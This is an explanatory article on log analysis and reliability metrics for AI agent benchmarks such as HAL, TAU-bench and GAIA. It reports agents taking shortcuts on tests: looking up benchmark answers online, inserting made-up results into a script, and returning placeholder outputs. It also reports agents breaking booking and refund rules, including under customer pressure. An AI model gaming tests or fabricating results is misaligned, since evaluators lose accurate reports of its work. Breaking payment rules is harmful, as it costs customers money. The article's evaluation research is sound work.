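On AssistantBench, the log analysis found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer online, in either a copy of the benchmark on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or a research paper. The abstract describes agents searching for the benchmark "instead of solving a task", but the published examples are milder. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the dataset after it appeared in a web search, and in one case continued without using the answer. GPT-4.1 found an answer in a paper's summary and also decided not to use it.

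The examples from the other two benchmarks are clearer. When DeepSeek V3 could not run a script on CORE-Bench, it edited the file to insert made-up results. o4-mini at low effort read an axis label from the source code instead of producing the figure. On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a matrix of zeros instead of doing the calculation. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents often take shortcuts, but they give examples, not rates, so it is unclear how much shortcuts raised the leaderboard's scores.

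Some failures would also cost a real customer money. In simulated flight bookings on TAU-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Without reasoning, it paid with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the charge. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 where the rules allowed $100. The benchmark gives these failures the same score as an agent that does nothing.

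All eight published cases of this kind come from the Few Shot scaffold, which puts worked examples in the agent's prompt. Log analysis showed that the example file in the benchmark's official repository contained tasks from the test itself. HAL had already spent about $1,000 on the runs, but it withdrew the scaffold and excluded its results. Seeing test tasks in advance should make mistakes less likely, so the leak does not obviously explain the mistakes in these eight cases, though an agent might have copied a wrong detail from a worked example.

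The log analysis covered only task-specific scaffolds, so it could not have revealed the ungraded TAU-bench episodes that Liu later found with the generalist scaffold. Anyone who reads the archived TAU-bench logs now also has to separate the agent's actions from the grader's.

### Why consistency needs repeated runs

Kapoor and colleagues ran most agents only once per benchmark because repeated runs were too expensive. A single run gives an estimate of accuracy but doesn't show whether an agent would solve the same tasks next time. Two measures of consistency across repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in k tries, and pass^k, the chance that it solves the task in all k.

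Suppose two agents each solve 60% of 100 tasks on average. Agent A always solves the same 60 and fails the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, and its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Agent B is more useful if someone can test each attempt and keep one that works, as with code that has good tests. Agent A is better for unattended work, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

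Faulty tasks can make agents look less reliable than they are. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined repeated runs of 13 models on TAU-bench Airline and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy given to the agent. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

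In both cases, the average agent solved about ten tasks every time. Almost no agent reliably solved the excluded tasks. Kirgis and colleagues had looked for faults partly among tasks that nearly every agent failed, and excluding such tasks would raise the score even if some were merely hard. But they checked each one by hand, and a separate paper, *Saber* (Cuadron et al., 2025), had already reported errors in 24 of the 50 tasks.

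A good pass^5 score can also hide a weakness. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke policy under this pressure about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues used language models to judge the logs. They argue that these judges need not be as unreliable as the agents, because finding a described behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right for simple behaviours, but less so when the judge has to decide whether an unusual solution was legitimate.

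### The reliability metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve metrics in four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They released the paper in February and revised it in June, after readers found a mistake in how it calculated outcome consistency. The table gives one central formula for each dimension.

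| Dimension | What it measures | Central formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out the same way | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that solved the task |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds when conditions change | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
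| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations) |

The formula for consistency gives 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes, their order and the resources it uses. Resource consistency is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over measures such as cost and time. If the testing software doubles every cost, as Liu found for many HAL runs, CV stays the same.

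The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA and the 26 TAU-bench airline tasks with no known errors. Each agent ran five times on each task, with the models' random sampling switched off where possible. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, injected tool faults or changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules. TAU-bench ran with a tool-calling scaffold, so the generalist scaffold's missing grades should not affect these results.

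### What the repeated runs found

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on TAU-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a page on HAL's reliability dashboard, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. The dashboard presents the same experiments, so it isn't independent evidence.

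Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order. Their use of time and money also varied, especially on GAIA. Rewording the instructions markedly reduced accuracy for several models on GAIA, but most frontier models lost little on TAU-bench.

Newer models, especially Claude models, estimated their overall success rate better than older ones. But on GAIA, models did not get noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some recent models got worse. On TAU-bench, most models' stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance, so users could not rely on it to choose which results to check. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

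The most recent models broke fewer rules on TAU-bench, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. This suggests that the leak was not the only cause of the costly mistakes in the withdrawn Few Shot runs.

The study offers little direct evidence on reasoning effort. It does not test a range of effort settings, and only GPT-5.2 appears both with and without reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but the gap in reliability was smaller than the gap in accuracy. Reasoning models were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on TAU-bench. The comparison also does not separate the effect of reasoning from those of model age and size. Four of the nine other models date from 2024, compared with one of the six reasoning models.

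The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study doesn't cover the GPT-5.6 models or Claude Sonnet 5. The DeepSWE results for those models come from repeated attempts, but the figures Sun and colleagues derived from them are forms of pass@k, which don't show how many tasks a model would solve on every attempt.

### Objections to the metrics

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would need no separate measure of reliability, but note that current agents are far from that point. Agents A and B above show why accuracy alone is not enough, since they are equally accurate but have very different uses. Consistency can be undesirable, for example in a brainstorming tool, so Rabanser and colleagues say users can leave out or reweight metrics that do not suit their purpose.

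The metrics also depend on accuracy more than the paper suggests. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency is 0.64 at 10% accuracy, zero at 50% and 0.64 again at 90%. A model that improves from 10% to 50% would therefore appear to become less consistent. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to the larger models' wider choice of solution paths, though they also note that low accuracy can produce consistent failure on hard GAIA tasks.

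Five runs are also too few to measure outcome consistency without bias. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2, because it will mostly succeed or mostly fail on some tasks by luck. Agent B should score 0.04 but would average 0.23.

Predictability depends on accuracy in a simpler way, since an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. All the agents were overconfident on TAU-bench, so some of the improvement in predictability there probably comes from higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates.

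Most models already score near the maximum for tool faults and changed formats, so the robustness scores have little room to rise. The fault test may be too easy. The researchers injected faults into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the injection software retries each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of the faults would survive all three retries, so about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The tool-fault and format metrics make up two ninths of the overall score, which limits how fast that score can grow compared with accuracy. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is better evidence of inconsistency, because it does not depend on the design of the fault test or the weighting of the overall score.

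The severity scale for safety is lenient too. GPT-4o is instructed to rate exposure of personal data as high severity, 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the metric counts that range as medium and gives it half weight. Rabanser and colleagues leave human validation of the safety judgements to future work. They also used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that others could give quite different results.

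In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues present the twelve metrics as a working substitute for that probability. They argue that nobody can yet estimate it for general-purpose agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure and no fixed range of tasks and conditions. A company that uses an agent for a narrow purpose, such as airline refunds, could define failure, tasks and conditions itself and measure the failure rate directly.
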